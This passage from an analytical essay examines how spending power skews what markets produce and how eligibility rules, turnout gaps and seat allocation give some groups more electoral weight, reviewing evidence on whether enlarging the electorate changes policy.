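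Firms keep launching products as long as each one earns at least 100, so the majority gets four products and the minority gets one. The fourth majority product adds only 31 customers, while a second minority product would add about 63 for the same cost. A planner who chose the market's result would have to value a majority customer at least twice as much as a minority customer, even though every customer pays the same price.

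Berry and colleagues estimated how much weight the radio market gave different groups of listeners in 2005. The market outcome matched the choice of a planner who gave white listeners two to three times the weight of black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners 1.5 to 2 times the weight of Hispanic listeners. The estimates account for people who listen to stations aimed at another group.

The invented example assumes equal incomes, but incomes differ in the real markets. Radio stations earn their money from advertisers, who may pay less to reach poorer audiences, so some of the apparent effect of group size could be an effect of wealth. But the example shows that equal incomes would not remove the bias.

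### The case for letting spending decide

*Consumer sovereignty* is the principle that buyers' choices should determine what firms make. Its defenders can accept nearly all of this evidence. They argue that somebody has to pay for development, and that it is better if the rich go first. The rich buy a product while it is expensive and unreliable, then competition and copying bring the price down for everyone else.

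Jaravel traces this idea to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter thought capitalism's typical achievement was bringing silk stockings within reach of factory girls, rather than supplying queens with more of them. Cars, street lighting and, more recently, mobile phones started with a few users and spread to the mass market. Even organic spinach partly supports the argument, because a poor household that wants it now pays only a little extra.

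Evidence on medicines also partly supports this. Acemoglu and Linn found that more drugs enter larger markets, but much of the increase came from generics, the cheap copies that arrive when patents expire. A large market therefore tends to get both more new drugs and more cheap versions of old ones.

But a product can only spread from rich people to poor people if both want it. Hepatitis C affects people in rich and poor countries, and Swissinfo reports that DNDi's drug first sold for under $300 in Malaysia, where a patented alternative cost $11,000. Even then, the low price depended on a non-profit developer and on drug companies willing to help it. Hardly any rich people get sleeping sickness, so there is almost no one to pay for the first version of a drug, and waiting for prices to fall doesn't help.

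Jaravel found a similar limit in shops. For every $10,000 more that a product category's customers earned on average, the share of spending that went to new products was 2.6 percentage points higher. The comparison is between categories, such as different foods and household goods, so it can't simply reflect rich people buying the same new products earlier. Some products spread to customers with other incomes, but many categories keep their own customers and improve at their own rate.

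A second defence, close to Mises's, is that people with more to spend earned their larger say by contributing to others. This has some force for a successful inventor but none for a newborn with malaria, who has had no chance to contribute anything.

The radio example also raises a problem for people who think the distribution of income is perfectly fair. When products have fixed costs, two people who spend the same amount don't have the same influence over what gets made, because the one with common tastes gets more choice for the same money. They should have the same influence if spending is a fair measure of contribution. Milton Friedman praised markets for giving each buyer what they want without making everyone conform. Waldfogel replies that "Markets may be more like politics than Friedman suggests", since in both a person gets more when more people want the same thing. Larger markets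 reduce the problem, and he expected satellite and internet radio to help listeners with rare tastes by pooling them across the country.

The defenders' best argument is that if the problem is poverty, governments can give poor people money and let them decide what to buy. Price controls are a clumsier remedy. A cap on drug prices helps current patients but reduces the revenue that funds new drugs, and the evidence that market size affects drug development is a reason to take that loss seriously. Governments that give cash also respect the judgment of people who would rather have a better roof than a new medicine.

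This seems right for food, clothing and anything else that firms already make. It works less well when the product doesn't exist yet. If patients would spend 1% of any extra income on a drug, a government would have to transfer $100 billion to them to create $1 billion in sales. Each patient also has little reason to save for a drug that may never arrive, because one person's savings won't affect whether a firm develops it.

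Firms also make their research decisions 10 to 20 years before the sales that justify them. A cash transfer would have to look secure for that long to affect research, and aid budgets don't look that secure. Donors can instead pay for the research directly, or promise in advance to buy a drug if someone develops it. Either method directs money to a particular medicine without capping prices, but the donor then decides which disease comes first.

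## Who is missing from the electorate?

More than 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election, according to Good Authority's *2024 brought high voter turnout*. The country had about 340 million residents, so most did not vote, and a little over half of these nonvoters had no right to vote.

| US residents in 2024 | Millions | Share of all residents |
|---|---|---|
| Voted | 155 | 46% |
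| Had the right to vote but didn't | 84 | 25% |
| Under 18 | 73 | 21% |
| Adults without citizenship | 24 | 7% |
| Adults without a vote because of a felony conviction | 4 | 1% |

These are round numbers, and the last is an estimate by the Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences. The number of non-citizens comes from comparing two sets of turnout rates. In 2024, 61.0% of all voting-age women reported voting (USAFacts, *How does voter turnout in the US differ by state, age, sex*), compared with 66.9% of those who were citizens (U.S. Census Bureau, *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available*, 2025). About 9% of voting-age women were therefore not U.S. citizens, and the same calculation gives 10% for men.

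### From residents to ballots

A group's share of the ballots depends on how large it is, how many of its members have the franchise, and how many of those vote:

share of ballots = (population share × eligibility rate × turnout) ÷ (the same product summed over all groups)

A group's weight in an election depends on every group's turnout, so it can fall when other people vote more, even if the group's own turnout stays the same.

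The next table applies the formula to age groups in 2024, assuming that 91% of adults in each group were eligible to vote. The turnout rates come from the Census Bureau's post-election survey, as reported by USAFacts. For people aged 18 to 24, this gives 31 million × 0.91 × 0.477, or 13.5 million ballots out of about 158 million.

| Age | Residents (millions) | Turnout | Ballots (millions) | Share of ballots | Ratio, all residents | Ratio, adult residents |
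|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 73 | none | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |
| 18–24 | 31 | 47.7% | 13.5 | 8.5% | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 25–44 | 92 | 60.2% | 50.4 | 31.9% | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| 45–64 | 83 | 70.0% | 52.9 | 33.4% | 1.37 | 1.08 |
| 65 and over | 61 | 74.7% | 41.5 | 26.2% | 1.46 | 1.15 |

The average resident over 65 had about 1.6 times the weight of the average resident aged 18 to 24. The real gap is probably a little wider, since older residents are more likely to be citizens. Measuring against all residents raises every adult group's ratio, because 73 million of those residents are children, who have no weight. This is the only reason the youngest adults look close to proportionally represented on that measure.

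### Exclusion by law

Most countries set the voting age for national elections at 18. Austria lowered it to 16 in 2007, and the United Kingdom's Representation of the People Bill would do the same. MPs voted on the bill at third reading, its last stage in the House of Commons, shortly before Stephen Morgan MP's *Portsmouth’s 16- & 17-year-olds a step closer to voting* (2026) appeared in early September. In late November the bill was still in committee in the House of Lords. Scotland and Wales already let 16-year-olds vote in their own elections.

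The UK bill to lower the voting age would add 1.7 million people to the electorate, according to Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*. About 48 million people were registered for the 2024 general election, so the new voters would make up roughly 3.4% of the enlarged electorate, and a smaller share of the ballots if they vote less often than older people. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) sets out amendments that would keep the age at 18, set it at 17, or require a referendum. The Conservative front bench has said it won't oppose the change because it was in Labour's manifesto.

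The usual argument for an age limit is that children aren't competent to choose a government, because they don't yet know enough or think independently enough. Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative peer, wants better civic education before any change, and objects that the bill would let 16-year-olds vote but not stand for election. Evidence from Austria somewhat weakens the competence argument. Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger found in 2012 that Austrians aged 16 and 17 chose parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did. No country tests adults for competence, and a test applied consistently would presumably exclude some adults too.

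I think the age limit has a better defence, which is that nearly everyone eventually reaches it. Because it excludes each person for the same 18 years, it doesn't favour any class or race over a lifetime. But it gives children's interests no direct weight in decisions about schools or debt that will affect them for longer than anyone else.

Rules that limit voting to citizens rest on *membership*, the idea that a political community belongs to people with a lasting commitment to it. New Zealand, by contrast, lets permanent residents vote in national elections once they have lived there for a year. In Britain, eligibility depends on the election. A French citizen who settles in Cardiff can vote for the Welsh parliament but not for the House of Commons. An amendment from Lord Frost would abolish the separate Scottish and Welsh franchises.

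Another argument is that the right to vote should depend on a person's *stake*, meaning how much they could gain or lose from what the government does. This supports excluding tourists, but it doesn't match existing rules well. Since 2024 a British citizen who left for Australia 30 years ago has been able to vote in House of Commons elections, while a French citizen who has paid British taxes for 30 years cannot. Similarly, Puerto Ricans are American citizens but cannot vote for president unless they move to one of the 50 states or the District of Columbia.

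Supporters of taking the vote from prisoners often say that someone who breaks the law has broken the terms of membership. In 2002, Canada's Supreme Court rejected a ban on prisoners voting. In the United States, Maine and Vermont let people vote from prison, while some other states withhold the vote long after a sentence ends. The membership argument seems weakest after the sentence ends, since the person has served the penalty and must still obey the law.

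The Sentencing Project estimates that felony rules barred about 4.5% of Black adults from voting in 2024, compared with 1.3% of other adults. If nothing else differed, the average Black adult would have about 3% less electoral weight than the average non-Black adult. Differences in turnout reduce Black Americans' weight several times as much.

### Everyone affected

The political theorist Robert Dahl proposed a much broader standard in *After the Revolution?* (1970). Under his principle of affected interests, everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government. Non-citizen residents and prisoners clearly qualify, and so do many people in other countries. If a country dams a river, farmers downstream in a neighboring country may lose more than most of the people who voted for the dam.

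Robert Goodin took the principle further in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He pointed out that the principle seems circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. To avoid this, the electorate would have to include anyone whom *any* possible decision could affect. A powerful government could do almost anything, so this would give nearly everyone on earth a vote on nearly everything.

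Many people reject the principle because of that conclusion. It would give someone barely affected by a decision the same vote as someone whose home it floods, and no country will let foreigners decide its elections. A common fallback is to include everyone who must obey the laws. Dahl later adopted a similar standard in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), which included all adults subject to the laws except people passing through and people with severe mental incapacity. The fallback covers settled immigrants but leaves out the downstream farmers. Goodin's argument still seems useful as a reminder of whom a ratio calculated among citizens leaves out.

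### Proving citizenship

Some people have the right to vote but lack the documents to prove it. In April 2025, the House of Representatives passed the SAVE Act, which would require anyone registering for federal elections to show proof of citizenship, such as a passport or birth certificate. The Senate had not passed it by the end of that year. Federal courts blocked a presidential order to add the requirement to the national registration form. A few states, including Arizona, New Hampshire and Wyoming, have passed their own rules.

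In a 2023 survey by the Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, and several partners, about 9% of voting-age US citizens, or 21 million people, didn't have ready access to documents proving their citizenship. The rate was 11% among citizens of colour and 8% among white citizens. Many could get the documents with some effort, so 21 million is an upper limit on the number who would be stopped by a rule requiring them for voter registration.

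Kansas's proof-of-citizenship rule, which took effect in 2013, blocked about 31,000 people from registering, roughly 12% of applicants, before courts stopped it. Nearly all were citizens, and a disproportionate number were young or had no party affiliation. The state had evidence that 39 non-citizens had registered since 1999. A rule like this blocks far more eligible people than ineligible ones, though supporters say that even a few illegal votes damage trust in elections.

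### Who stays home

Surveys that ask people whether they voted overstate turnout. *Racial/Ethnic and Socioeconomic Status Differences in Voting Behavior* uses the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey in which 80% of respondents said they had voted in 2024. Actual turnout among eligible citizens was 64%. Some respondents misreported, since many people are embarrassed to admit that they didn't vote. People who agree to answer a long survey about politics are also more likely to vote.

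Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Trump’s 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, checked Pew Research Center survey answers against official records. States record who voted, but not for whom, and companies compile these records into national files. Pew counted panel members as voters only if they said they had voted and at least one of three such files confirmed it. It found 94% of its panel members in the files and treated the rest as nonvoters.

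The check removes false claims, but it doesn't make the sample representative. According to the Daily Herald, 7,100 of the 8,942 citizens Pew surveyed were confirmed voters. That 79% is about as high as the academic survey's figure, so Pew weights its respondents to make turnout in the sample match the official total.

False claims of having voted matter most when some groups make them more often than others. The Good Authority article estimates that Black turnout in 2024 was 11 points below white turnout based on self-reports, and about 16 points below when official records are included. Self-reports also suggested that Black turnout had passed white turnout in 2012, when it had only matched it. But people who have recently moved or changed their name can be harder to find in the records, and Pew would then count a voter as a nonvoter. This may slightly exaggerate the gap for young people.

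Citizens under 30 made up 20% of the age-eligible population in 2024 but 15% of confirmed voters. College graduates were 41% of voters and 22% of nonvoters. With turnout at 64%, this means about 77% of graduates voted, compared with about 51% of people with no education beyond high school.

The gaps grow over several elections, because many people vote only for president. Pew Research Center's *Voter turnout, 2020-2024* follows the same citizens through the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024. The average citizen old enough to vote in all three cast 1.73 ballots:

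| Citizens aged 22 and over | Voted in all three | Voted in none | Average ballots cast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–29 | 16% | 41% | 1.11 | 0.64 |
| Aged 65 and over | 63% | 15% | 2.26 | 1.31 |
| No college degree | 35% | 32% | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| College degree | 54% | 14% | 2.14 | 1.24 |
| Hispanic | 25% | 41% | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| Black | 27% | 37% | 1.36 | 0.79 |
| White | 48% | 20% | 1.95 | 1.13 |

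Citizens over 65 cast about twice as many ballots per person as citizens in their twenties. Much of this gap doesn't show up in the 2024 election alone.

The figures on income are less reliable because they come from self-reports. In PRRI's *Breaking Down the Differences Between Voters and Non-Voters in the 2024 Election*, people with incomes below $50,000 made up 27% of Americans and 16% of voters, while those with incomes of at least $100,000 made up 45% of Americans and 58% of voters. The ratio of voter share to population share was 0.59 for the poorer group and 1.29 for the richer one, so the average person in the richer group had about 2.2 times as much weight in the election. This gap is smaller than the gap in spending between high earners and everyone else, but it also favors people with higher incomes.

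Part of the income gap in voting reflects differences in education. Among white respondents without a high school diploma in the academic survey, the statistical model predicts that 54% of those with incomes under $30,000 would report voting, compared with 75% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. For poor respondents with a bachelor's degree, it predicts 84%. Education therefore seems to matter more than income, although income still matters among people with the same education.

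It is less clear how much of the racial gap comes from income and education. In the same survey, the difference between Black and white respondents disappears once the model also accounts for factors such as age, home ownership and region, while Latino respondents remain less likely to vote. But the survey relies on self-reports, which understate the Black–white gap. Using voter files, the Brennan Center found that income and education could not fully explain the racial gap, and that in 2022 white Americans voted at higher rates than others in every state except Hawaii.

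Low turnout doesn't always hurt the same party. Pew found that people who didn't vote in 2024 were almost evenly split between the candidates, so full turnout probably wouldn't have changed the popular vote much.

### The midterms of November 2026

Midterm elections, which choose members of Congress but not a president, usually widen the age gap in turnout. In 2022, 26% of eligible citizens under 30 voted, compared with 64% of those over 60, according to the political scientist David Hopkins, quoted in Political Wire's *The ‘Almost Young’ May Decide This Election* (2026).

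Turnout in 2026 was the second-highest for a midterm since 1914, behind only 2018. Suzuki (2026), in *Young people turned out in near-record numbers for the 2026 midterms*, puts turnout among people aged 18 to 29 at 27%. That was one of their highest midterm rates in at least 30 years. Still, CIRCLE's *The Youth Vote in 2026* (2026) reports an election-night poll that put their share of all votes at 10%. If they are still about 20% of eligible citizens, the ratio of their share of votes to their share of eligible citizens was roughly 0.5, well below the 0.75 of 2024.

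The evidence conflicts on whether young people made up a larger share of voters than in 2022. CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, reports that their share of votes fell from 12% to 10%. But Henderson's *Young, diverse voters showed up to vote as older voters stayed home* reports that in official records from Georgia and Colorado, turnout rose most among people aged 18 to 25 and fell among those over 40. These records are better evidence than the provisional poll behind CIRCLE's figure, but they cover only two states, so they can't settle the national question.

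Young people also move in and out of the electorate more than others. A third of the under-30s who voted for a Democratic House candidate in 2026 had not voted in 2024, according to KPBS's *Turnout fueled historic midterm shift toward Democrats among young voters* (2026). Some had just turned 18. Others live away from home or move often, which makes registering harder, and some have little control over their working hours.

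The racial turnout gap narrowed in parts of the South. *Surprising Turnout Rates in 2026 Midterms* (Morris, 2026) found that turnout in Georgia rose sharply among Black voters and dipped among white voters. *Turnout among Black voters surged in the Deep South* (Strength In Numbers, 2026) estimates that Black voters made up 33% of the Mississippi electorate, up from 30% in 2024. About 37% of the state's residents are Black, so the ratio of their share of the electorate to their share of the population rose from roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Scott Colom, a Democrat, won a Senate seat there after leading by about 1,800 votes in the early count. Strength In Numbers calculates that he would have lost by about four points if the electorate had looked as it did in 2024 and each group had voted as it did in 2026.

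### Unequal seats

Ballots can also differ in how much representation they buy. When places have different numbers of voters per seat, the formula needs another factor:

share of weight = (ballots × seats per ballot) ÷ (the same product summed over all groups)

Every state has two seats in the US Senate. Wyoming has about 590,000 residents and California about 39 million, so a Wyoming resident has about 67 times the weight of a Californian. Wyoming's representation ratio is about 12, because it has 2% of the seats and 0.17% of the population. California's is about 0.17. The 700,000 residents of Washington, D.C. have no senators, so their ratio is zero. Defenders of the rule say that the Senate represents states and that equal seats protect small ones from being outvoted on everything. The rule also shifts weight toward white and rural residents, because the smallest states tend to be whiter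 and more rural than the country as a whole.

Low turnout gives each ballot more weight, because a state keeps its seats however few people vote. According to Henderson, about 33% of eligible citizens voted in West Virginia in 2026, compared with more than 63% in Minnesota, so each West Virginian who voted had more influence than they would have had at higher turnout. Ballots also differ in weight in the House of Representatives, where states draw districts with equal numbers of residents, including children and non-citizens. If two districts each have 760,000 residents but one casts 300,000 ballots and the other 200,000, a ballot in the second counts 1.5 times as much. Non-citizens therefore add weight to the votes of citizens in their districts, whether or not those citizens want the same things.

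## Does policy change when the electorate changes?

American elections give less weight to people who are young, poor or not white. This affects policy only if those people want something different from other voters and politicians have a reason to respond. Changes in who votes offer the best evidence because they leave much else the same. Some of these changes moved large amounts of public money, and others had no measurable effect.

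### The median voter

The usual prediction comes from *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981). In its model, the government taxes everyone's earnings at the same rate and pays the money back in equal amounts per person. People who earn less than average can gain from this, while those who earn more lose. Poorer voters want a higher tax, so majority rule leads to the rate preferred by the voter with the median income. Most countries have a few very high earners who pull the average above the median, so this voter usually wants some redistribution.

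Voters in the model also know that people work less when taxes go up, and this stops the median voter from equalising all incomes. The median voter's ideal tax rate meets this condition:

average income + (tax rate × change in average income as the rate rises) = median voter's income

The left side is the extra payment per person from a slightly higher rate, and the right side is the extra tax the median voter pays. The second term on the left is negative because higher taxes reduce earnings.

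Suppose five people would earn 10, 20, 30, 60 and 130 without taxes, an average of 50. Suppose also that a 20% tax cuts everyone's earnings by 20%, a 30% tax by 30%, and so on. A voter's ideal rate is then (50 − own untaxed income) ÷ (100 − own untaxed income), or zero for anyone above the average. If only the richest three can vote, the median voter's untaxed income is 60 and there is no tax. If all five can vote, the median voter's untaxed income is 30 and the tax is 29%. Even a voter who earned nothing would want a rate of only 50%, because a higher rate would raise less money.

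The two new voters change the result because both are poorer than the old median voter. If one had been richer and the other poorer, the median voter would have stayed the same.

Meltzer and Richard's model also implies that redistribution should grow when average income rises relative to the median. This prediction has done badly in empirical tests. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, tested it on American states between 1979 and 1991, and their results conflicted with Meltzer and Richard's own. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, also reports that state data contradict it.

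That leaves open what happens when poorer people gain the vote. Comparing democracies with autocracies doesn't settle the question, because they differ in many other ways. Changes within a country that reached some places before others provide better evidence. Most of this evidence concerns health and education, which the model leaves out, so these studies test the broader idea that policy moves towards what new voters want.

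### Women's suffrage and child deaths

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) used these dates to look for sudden breaks in each state's trends in legislators' votes, public spending and deaths. Child mortality fell by 8–15% after women gained the vote, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

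The likely cause was public health work. Scientists had recently shown that bacteria cause many diseases, and women's organisations led campaigns to teach families simple precautions such as washing hands and boiling water. After suffrage, local public health spending rose by about 35%, according to Almendron's *It’s Susan B. Anthony Day. Here’s how women’s suffrage changed the world*. Health workers then took the campaigns door to door.

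States did not adopt women's suffrage at random, and a state that let women vote might have been about to improve its health services anyway. To address this, Miller checked whether the suffrage dates lined up with those of other reforms of the period, such as minimum-wage laws for women. He also found that deaths fell only from infectious diseases that depend on hygiene. If families had just been getting richer, deaths from other causes should probably have fallen too.

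Most women lived in the same households as men, so they were not poorer in the sense that matters for Meltzer and Richard's model. They seem to have changed policy because they cared more about child welfare. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Who Benefited from Women's Suffrage?*, found that disadvantaged children who grew up after suffrage got considerably more schooling, especially Black children and white children in the South. Some of the benefits therefore reached families with little political power, since many Black women in the South still could not vote.

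Politicians also acted before they knew how women would vote. In 1921, about a year after women gained the vote nationwide, Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which funded health care for mothers and infants. Women's turnout was at first much lower than men's. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that politicians later reversed some of the early gains, and Congress let the Sheppard–Towner money run out in 1929. A plausible explanation is that politicians had feared women would vote as a bloc and stopped worrying when they didn't.

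### The Voting Rights Act and state money

Seven southern states required people to pass a literacy test to register to vote. Officials applied the tests more often and more strictly to Black applicants. In Mississippi, fewer than 8% of eligible Black residents were registered shortly before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the tests. By 1967, more than half of eligible Black residents were registered in every southern state.

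In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) tested whether state governments sent more money to places where Black people lived after some southern states lost their literacy tests in 1965. They compared counties with large and small Black populations before and after that year. Funding for these counties might have diverged anyway because of civil rights campaigns or school desegregation, so they made the same comparison in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, southern states that had a history of keeping Black people from voting but no literacy test. Their estimate is how much more the funding gap between the two groups of counties changed in the states that lost their tests.

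The average county in those states gained 12.4% more in state money per resident than a comparison county with the same Black share of population. The extra gain was about 5% for every additional 10 percentage points of Black population. Turnout in presidential elections rose by about 13% more in the average affected county, so state money increased roughly in line with turnout.

Most of the money was for schools. Black southerners were a minority of the electorate in every state, and the number of Black officeholders did not rise sharply until about two decades later. White politicians therefore kept their seats but changed their policies. Cascio and Washington point out that a governor can give several groups better roads and schools at once, so a group can gain money without outvoting the others.

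County figures cannot show that the money reached Black children, because a white school district in a largely Black county could have received it. Earlier case studies of southern towns, however, did find better street paving and rubbish collection in Black neighbourhoods. The year-by-year estimates are also noisy. In the version with the fewest controls, the difference between the two groups of states is statistically significant only in 1977.

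### Electronic ballots in Brazil

Brazilians already had universal suffrage in the 1990s, but many of their ballots did not count. Voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number, and 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998, São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for its state legislature alone. Officials threw out ballots that were blank or that they could not match to a candidate.

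The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a keypad like a telephone's. The voter typed a number, saw the candidate's photograph and confirmed the choice. In 1998 there were too few machines for every municipality, so almost all of them went to those with more than 40,500 registered voters.

Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above and just below the cutoff for using voting machines, which were otherwise very similar. About 78% of ballots for the state legislature were valid just below the cutoff and about 90% just above it, though turnout was the same. There was no such gap in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. The machines raised the share of valid ballots by 15 percentage points in municipalities with more illiteracy and by 9 points elsewhere. They also seem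 to have helped left-wing parties, although that result is weaker when Fujiwara looks only at municipalities very close to the cutoff.

The evidence on policy comes from state governments. States where most voters lived in large municipalities gained most of their new valid votes in 1998, while states of small towns gained most of theirs in 2002. Health spending grew faster in the first group after 1998 and in the second after 2002. To explain this pattern, an unrelated cause would have had to switch from the first group to the second at the same time as the elections.

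Fujiwara estimates that electronic voting machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of Brazilian voters, mostly people with little education. This change raised state health spending by 34% over eight years. Among uneducated mothers, the share with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies born weighing under 2.5 kg fell by half a percentage point. More educated mothers, who were more likely to use private care, had no such gains.

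*Free or fair elections?* argues that the voting machines also affected fraud, by stopping officials from adding false votes during the count but making it more attractive to have people vote more than once. Part of the effect on policy could therefore come from changes in fraud. The better results for uneducated mothers fit Fujiwara's explanation, but politicians who could no longer cheat at the count might also have tried harder to win poor people's votes.

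### Compulsory voting

Governments can also change the electorate by fining people who don't vote. Australian states introduced compulsory voting at different times between 1914 and 1941. Before that, wealthy Australians voted far more than working-class ones, according to Anthony Fowler's Good Authority summary of his research.

Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, found that Australia's adoption of compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7–10 points. Suppose turnout rose from 66% to 90%, so new voters cast 27% of the ballots. If Labor had 45% of the vote before and existing voters didn't change their minds, it must have won about 70–80% of the new voters. That is a very large difference between new and existing voters, though possible in a country whose parties had formed along class lines.

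Fowler also compared Australia with other rich countries and concluded that compulsory voting increased national spending on pensions. This finding is less convincing because it rests on one country, where other things may have raised pension spending in the same years.

Swiss voters decide many policies in referendums. *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* reports that enforced compulsory voting in Switzerland raised support for left-wing positions by up to 20 percentage points.

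Austria is the main counterexample. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2017) compares elections from 1949 to 2010 in Austria's nine states, which introduced and dropped compulsory voting at different times. The laws raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, even though the authorities rarely enforced the fines. The study found no effect on how much governments spent, what they spent it on or which parties won.

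In surveys, the Austrians who voted only because of the law tended to be uninformed, uninterested in politics and unattached to any party, which may explain why policy did not change. The researchers caution in a Cato Institute research brief that the results are specific to Austria. But the study covers many elections and measures spending directly, so it is good evidence that higher turnout can leave policy unchanged.

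### If everyone had voted in 2024

Donald Trump would still have won the 2024 popular vote by 48% to 45% if every eligible American had voted, according to a Pew Research Center survey of voters and nonvoters reported in NPR's *Trump still would have won in 2024 even if everyone had turned* (2025). He actually won by 49.7% to 48.2%.

The estimate is easy to reproduce from the 64% turnout and the near-even split among nonvoters. Hartig and colleagues found that 44% of them would have chosen Trump and 40% Kamala Harris, with the rest preferring someone else. Weighting voters and nonvoters by their numbers gives:

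- Trump: 0.64 × 49.7% + 0.36 × 44% = 47.6%
- Harris: 0.64 × 48.2% + 0.36 × 40% = 45.2%

Adding more than a third of the electorate would have changed the margin by only about a point.

Democrats had led among nonvoters since at least the 1960s. In 2020, nonvoters preferred Joe Biden to Trump by 46% to 35%, and including their preferences would have increased Biden's lead from about 4.5 points to nearly 7. A party that expects to gain from full turnout may be relying on a pattern that has already ended.

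Nonvoters' answers also do not reliably predict how they would vote. In 2024, 48% of them identified with or leaned towards the Democrats, but only 40% said they would have voted for Harris. Some had probably given the choice little thought. If everybody had to vote, the parties would run different campaigns and perhaps choose different candidates. The estimate holds campaigns and candidates fixed, so it cannot show what policy would be after several elections with full turnout.

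### Why some changes matter more

The effect of new voters on an election result depends on how many there are and how much they differ from existing voters:

change in a party's share = new voters' share of ballots × (party's support among new voters − its support among existing voters)

If new voters cast 11% of ballots and support for a party is 5 points higher among them than among existing voters, the party's vote share rises by about half a point. If the gap is 40 points, it rises by 4.4 points.

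| Change | Size | How the newcomers differed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage, United States | Roughly doubled the electorate | Cared more about child welfare | Child mortality down 8–15% |
| End of literacy tests, American South | Turnout up about 13% more in the average affected county | Poorer, and lived in identifiable places | State money per resident up 12.4% more |
| Electronic voting, Brazil | About 12% of ballots | Less educated, and relied on public clinics | State health spending up 34% |
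| Compulsory voting, Australia | Turnout up 24 points | More working-class | Labor's vote up 7–10 points |
| Compulsory voting, Austria | Turnout up about 10 points | Less informed and less partisan | None found |

Brazil and Austria are the most useful pair to compare. The two changes added a similar share of ballots, but Brazil's led to a large increase in health spending and Austria's had no detectable effect, so size can't be the whole explanation. *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (Hoffman et al., World Economic Forum, 2016) makes the same comparison. It argues that there was no reason to expect people who vote to avoid a fine to want different policies from the average voter, whereas women in America and uneducated Brazilians clearly had distinct needs.

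Policy can also change when election results don't. If every party offers the new voters something, none gains an advantage, and vote shares stay much the same. This is roughly what happened in the South, where sitting politicians redirected money. To adapt this way, parties need to know what the new voters want and believe that they will vote on it. Black southerners voted cohesively and lived in places where the state could build a school. Politicians knew much less about what Austria's reluctant voters wanted or whether they would vote on it.

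The size of the benefits also depended on how much governments had already done. Teaching families to boil water is cheap, and it saved many lives because few health departments had tried it. In a country with good clinics, new voters could shift the budget by as much but save far fewer children.

### Do equal ballots bring equal influence?

Even if everyone voted, politicians could still pay more attention to affluent citizens, since people with money can donate, lobby and run for office. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Gilens and Page, is the best-known study of this and covers 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated support among Americans with the median income and among those at the 90th percentile, who earn more than 90% of the population. They also recorded which side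 major interest groups took and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

When Gilens and Page looked at middle-income and affluent people separately, proposals with more support from either group were more likely to become policy. The coefficient, which measures the strength of this relationship, was 0.64 for middle-income people and 0.81 for affluent people. When they put both groups and interest groups into one statistical model, it fell to 0.03 for middle-income people and 0.76 for affluent people. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that the middle class gets what it wants mainly when affluent people or organised interests want it too.

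Newspapers soon went beyond the data by reporting that America was an oligarchy. People at the 90th percentile are mostly well-paid professionals and managers, and surveys reach too few billionaires to measure their preferences.

The two groups also hold very similar views. Their levels of support across the proposals had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. A statistical model can separate their influence only by using the cases where they differ. Survey estimates also contain errors, and when two imprecise measures move together, the model can attribute nearly all the influence to whichever happens to follow policy slightly more closely.

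In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's test can underestimate the influence of middle-income people by a wide margin. He also reanalyzed their data and found that when average and affluent Americans disagreed, average Americans got their way about as often as affluent ones. Gilens and Page's full model explains only about 7% of the variation in which proposals succeed.

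*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class were on the same side for about 90% of policy proposals over two decades. They were opposed on the other 185, where the gap in support averaged only about 11 percentage points. The rich won on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%, a difference of about 11 proposals. If a fair coin had decided each one, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40% of the time.

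An even split of policy wins between two groups is weaker evidence of equal influence than it seems. Most proposals fail regardless of who supports them, so the side that opposes a change usually wins. If neither group had any influence but each opposed the change half the time, each would still win about half of the disagreements.

Branham and colleagues estimate that the government adopted about 38% of the proposals that only the rich favoured, 37% of those that only the middle class favoured, and 19% of those that only the poor favoured. These figures suggest that the poor have less influence than the other two groups, but give little sign of a gap between the middle class and the rich.

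Gilens replies, with good reason, that counting majorities throws away information. If 51% of middle-income people and 90% of affluent people support a tax cut, the two groups are counted as agreeing, even though middle-income people are almost evenly split. If the figures are 49% and 51%, the groups are counted as disagreeing, even though their views barely differ. In his earlier book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he looked at proposals where the groups' support differed by more than 10 points. Policy on those proposals followed the affluent and had almost no relationship to what middle-income people wanted.

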